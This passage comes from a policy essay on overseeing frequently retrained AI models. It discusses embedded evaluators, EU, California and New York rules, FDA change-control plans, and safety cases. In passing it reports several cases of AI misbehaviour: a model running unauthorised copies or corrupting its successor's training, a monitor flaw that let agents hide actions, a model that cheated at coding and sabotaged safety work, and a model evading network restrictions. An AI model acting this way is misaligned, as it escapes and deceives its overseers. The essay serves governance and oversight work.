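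A company could let a model learn continually internally and release only frozen snapshots of it. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* describes this as plausible for models whose updates are unlimited and hard to inspect, as long as neither competitors nor regulators push developers to release the learning model itself, but leaves open how likely it is. Developers would then release snapshots about as often as they could test them thoroughly, and each would replace the one customers had been using.

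This seems the most practical of the remedies, because customers again use the version that the developer tested. If testing took two weeks, each snapshot would be about 67 five-hour updates behind the internal model when customers received it. That delay would hardly matter for most skills, and the notes file could cover urgent changes in the meantime.

Customers would be safer, but the company's own staff would use the least tested version. *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), by the evaluation company Apollo Research, argues that some of the worst risks arise during this internal use. A misaligned model might run unauthorised copies of itself or corrupt the training of its successor. According to Apollo, tests of the final checkpoint could not have caught the behaviour behind the July attack on Hugging Face, because that behaviour arose much earlier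 in development. The private learner would therefore need monitoring and limits on its access from the start.

### How long outside evaluators get

Outside evaluators have traditionally received a nearly finished model shortly before its public release. Since September 2026, several companies have promised to let them work in-house, with access closer to that of employees.

| Evaluators | Time inside the company | Control over publication |
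|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, one researcher each | 21 July to 11 August 2026 | OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the evaluators could not independently disclose the redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, six people | Four months | OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| METR at Anthropic, six people | Ongoing since October 2026 | Anthropic may remove only narrow categories of information and cannot block publication |

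A five-hour loop would produce about 100 versions during the first of these reviews and over 580 during the second. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that the evaluators in the first review examined OpenAI's monitoring system as it stood on or before 21 July, while the company was already expanding it. They found a flaw that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. By the time they published a summary on 22 October, OpenAI said it had fixed all the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the evaluators had not verified the fixes.

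The newer arrangements give evaluators more time. METR's researchers at Anthropic have company laptops, office space and access roughly comparable to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says the company is also working with SecureBio and Accenture and is in early talks with others.

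OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. OpenAI gives each evaluator the materials it considers necessary for a particular assessment. METR will still be able to sample checkpoints from the company's largest reinforcement-learning run, so it won't have to rely only on a test of the final version.

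Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators try to confirm or disprove specific safety claims made by the developer. Frequent retraining makes this approach more attractive, because a test score applies only to the checkpoint that was tested. One of the claims Apollo is examining at OpenAI is that training gave the models no incentive to subvert their developers. If an evaluator confirms such a claim about a reward system, the finding can apply to every version trained with it, until someone changes the reward or the model finds a new way to exploit it.

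### What counts as a new model in law

Lawmakers don't seem to have planned for models that are updated every five hours. The EU's AI Act places duties on companies that provide general-purpose models, with heavier duties for models that pose "systemic risk", which by default include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations. In its guidelines of July 2025, the European Commission counts everything a provider does to a model after its main pretraining run begins as part of the same model's lifecycle. On that reading, a developer could release 1,750 updates in a year without creating a new model.

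The guidelines have a different rule for a company that modifies somebody else's model. It normally becomes a provider in its own right if the modification uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original. This could matter for a company like Cursor, which built Composer on Moonshot's Kimi. If each update took 0.05% of the original computing, no single update would come near the threshold, but 667 of them, or about four and a half months' worth, would together pass it. Whether the company became a provider would then depend on whether regulators add the updates up.

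The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to help show that they comply with the Act, deals more directly with changes to a model. Signatories send the EU's AI Office a report on each systemic-risk model, explaining why they consider its risks acceptable. They have to update the report if they have reason to believe that this justification no longer holds, for example because further post-training has materially changed the model's capabilities. If they make such a change deliberately, they have to finish the new assessment before they release the changed model.

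According to Blockport's *OpenAI releases Frontier Governance Framework for enterprises*, OpenAI reconsiders its reports on its most capable models at least every six months. A model retrained and released every five hours would go through about 880 versions in that time. Each change might be too small to matter even if the total change was large, so a developer should compare the current version with the one in its last report. If it compared only consecutive versions, it might conclude that it never had to update the report.

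California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new covered model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. For developers with annual revenue above $500 million, the report must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. The law requires these large developers to explain in their published safety frameworks how they decide whether a modification is substantial, but it sets no numerical threshold.

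This leaves developers a lot of discretion. A careful company might publish a new report whenever a dangerous-capability score had moved five points since the last one, while a less careful company could apply its threshold to each update separately and never reach it. Developers also have 15 days to report most critical safety incidents to the state, and in that time a model retrained every five hours would have been replaced 72 times.

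New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Its final version closely follows California's law, so what counts as a substantial modification is likely to matter there too. Its deadline for reporting incidents is much shorter than California's, at 72 hours, but a model could still go through 14 new versions in that time.

The requirements in companies' own safety frameworks mostly depend on what a model can do. Under OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a system that reaches "High" capability in an area such as biology or cybersecurity needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and one that reaches "Critical" also needs them during development. An update can add new duties only if it takes the model across a threshold. This is a sensible rule, but the developer has to test for dangerous capabilities frequently to notice when that happens. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls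 AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework.

An Anthropic policy from October 2024 called for a new full assessment once six months' worth of fine-tuning and similar improvements had accumulated, even if no single improvement was large. Anthropic has since rewritten the policy, but a rule like this would suit frequent retraining well, perhaps with a shorter period.

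### Approving changes in advance

Regulators of medical devices have already dealt with software that changes after approval. In the United States, a manufacturer normally needs a new review from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before making a significant change to a device. In 2022 Congress allowed the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" together with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes in the plan without new applications.

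In its guidance on AI devices, finalised in December 2024, the FDA asks manufacturers for a description of the planned changes, a protocol for making and testing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. The protocol covers the new data, the retraining, the tests each version must pass and how the manufacturer will release it. The assessment must also cover the combined effect of the changes.

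For example, a company might sell software that detects bleeding in brain scans. Its plan could allow retraining on images from new scanners, as long as every version it releases still finds at least 95% of the bleeds in a hidden test set. The company would need a new review to make the software detect tumours as well, because that would change what the device is for.

A plan for a coding model could similarly allow retraining every five hours on users' reactions to code, but require a new review before the developer gave the model new tools or changed the reward. Each version would have to pass a short test and stay within drift limits, and the full tests would run every two weeks. If a version failed a test, the service would return to the last good version. Regulators could examine the plan, which would stay the same while the weights changed.

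The medical version has an advantage because a device for reading brain scans has one purpose and doctors can check its answers. A chatbot has thousands of uses, many without a correct answer, and training can change behaviour that the developer didn't mean to change. In Anthropic's experiments, a model that learned to cheat at coding also sabotaged safety work. A plan for a language model would therefore need broad tests of the model's behaviour even after a narrow, seemingly minor change, such as one to the coding reward.

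The EU's AI Act contains a similar idea for high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. If a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider specified in its original assessment don't count as substantial modifications. Those provisions have not yet taken effect, and they don't apply to general-purpose models as such. California's SB 53 has no equivalent because the state doesn't approve models before release. A developer could still publish such a plan voluntarily and let outside evaluators check whether its updates follow the plan.

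### Safety cases for a training loop

A safety case is another way to approve a process before all its results exist. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases, long used in other safety-critical industries, as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. For frequent retraining, the argument might be that the rewards don't favour misconduct, that monitors would detect misconduct if they did, and that staff could stop the loop before it did serious harm.

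OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes that developers be required to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement-learning run. It calls full safety cases a long-term aim and acknowledges that they will be hard to make as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines cover only reinforcement-learning training, not deployment. A loop like Cursor's combines training and deployment, so the guidelines would cover only the training part.

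Several of the proposals would still suit such a loop. OpenAI wants developers to keep tamper-proof records of agents' actions and to stop rewarding models for exploiting faults in their environments. IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则* reports that several senior managers could each veto a run, and that training would pause automatically if nobody acknowledged a serious alert in time. Developers should also be able to trace where a misaligned model's output went, for example into training data or grading. Such tracing would be especially valuable in a chain of updates, where one bad version can help train the next.

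Anthropic has said that a full safety case could be hundreds of pages long. No company could write and review a new one for each update if the model were updated every five hours, so a single case would have to cover the whole retraining loop and specify the conditions under which it no longer applied. This would be much like a change control plan, with more emphasis on why the developer expects the safeguards to work.

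By November, OpenAI had made safety cases part of its own process. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says a model must pass a safety review before it moves from research to internal use, and another before public use. The company acknowledges that its requirements slow releases. If each review took a day, OpenAI could not review every version produced by a five-hour retraining loop. It would have to approve a range of updates in advance or release fewer of them.

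OpenAI has also shown that it can interrupt training. After a model in training got around its network restrictions on 20 September, the company stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The company now has a system that can halt output from research models within 35 seconds of a stop order. Pausing retraining would disrupt users little in a service that runs on frozen checkpoints, because the last good version could keep working.

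On 30 November, OpenAI went further and proposed industry-wide capability thresholds. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each one, and the first would focus on whether they could reliably monitor a model's behaviour, according to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026). OpenAI suggests setting the thresholds partly by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text:

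perplexity = exp(average of −log p)

Here p is the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of 25% has a perplexity of 4. Lower perplexity is better.

Perplexity would be a poor trigger for reviews of frequent reinforcement-learning updates, which can make a model much better at tasks without making it better at predicting text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that the measure misses gains from step-by-step reasoning and is hard to compare between laboratories, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI proposes combining it with other evaluations, and decisions about when to review a model that changes every few hours would have to depend mostly on those. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the thresholds.
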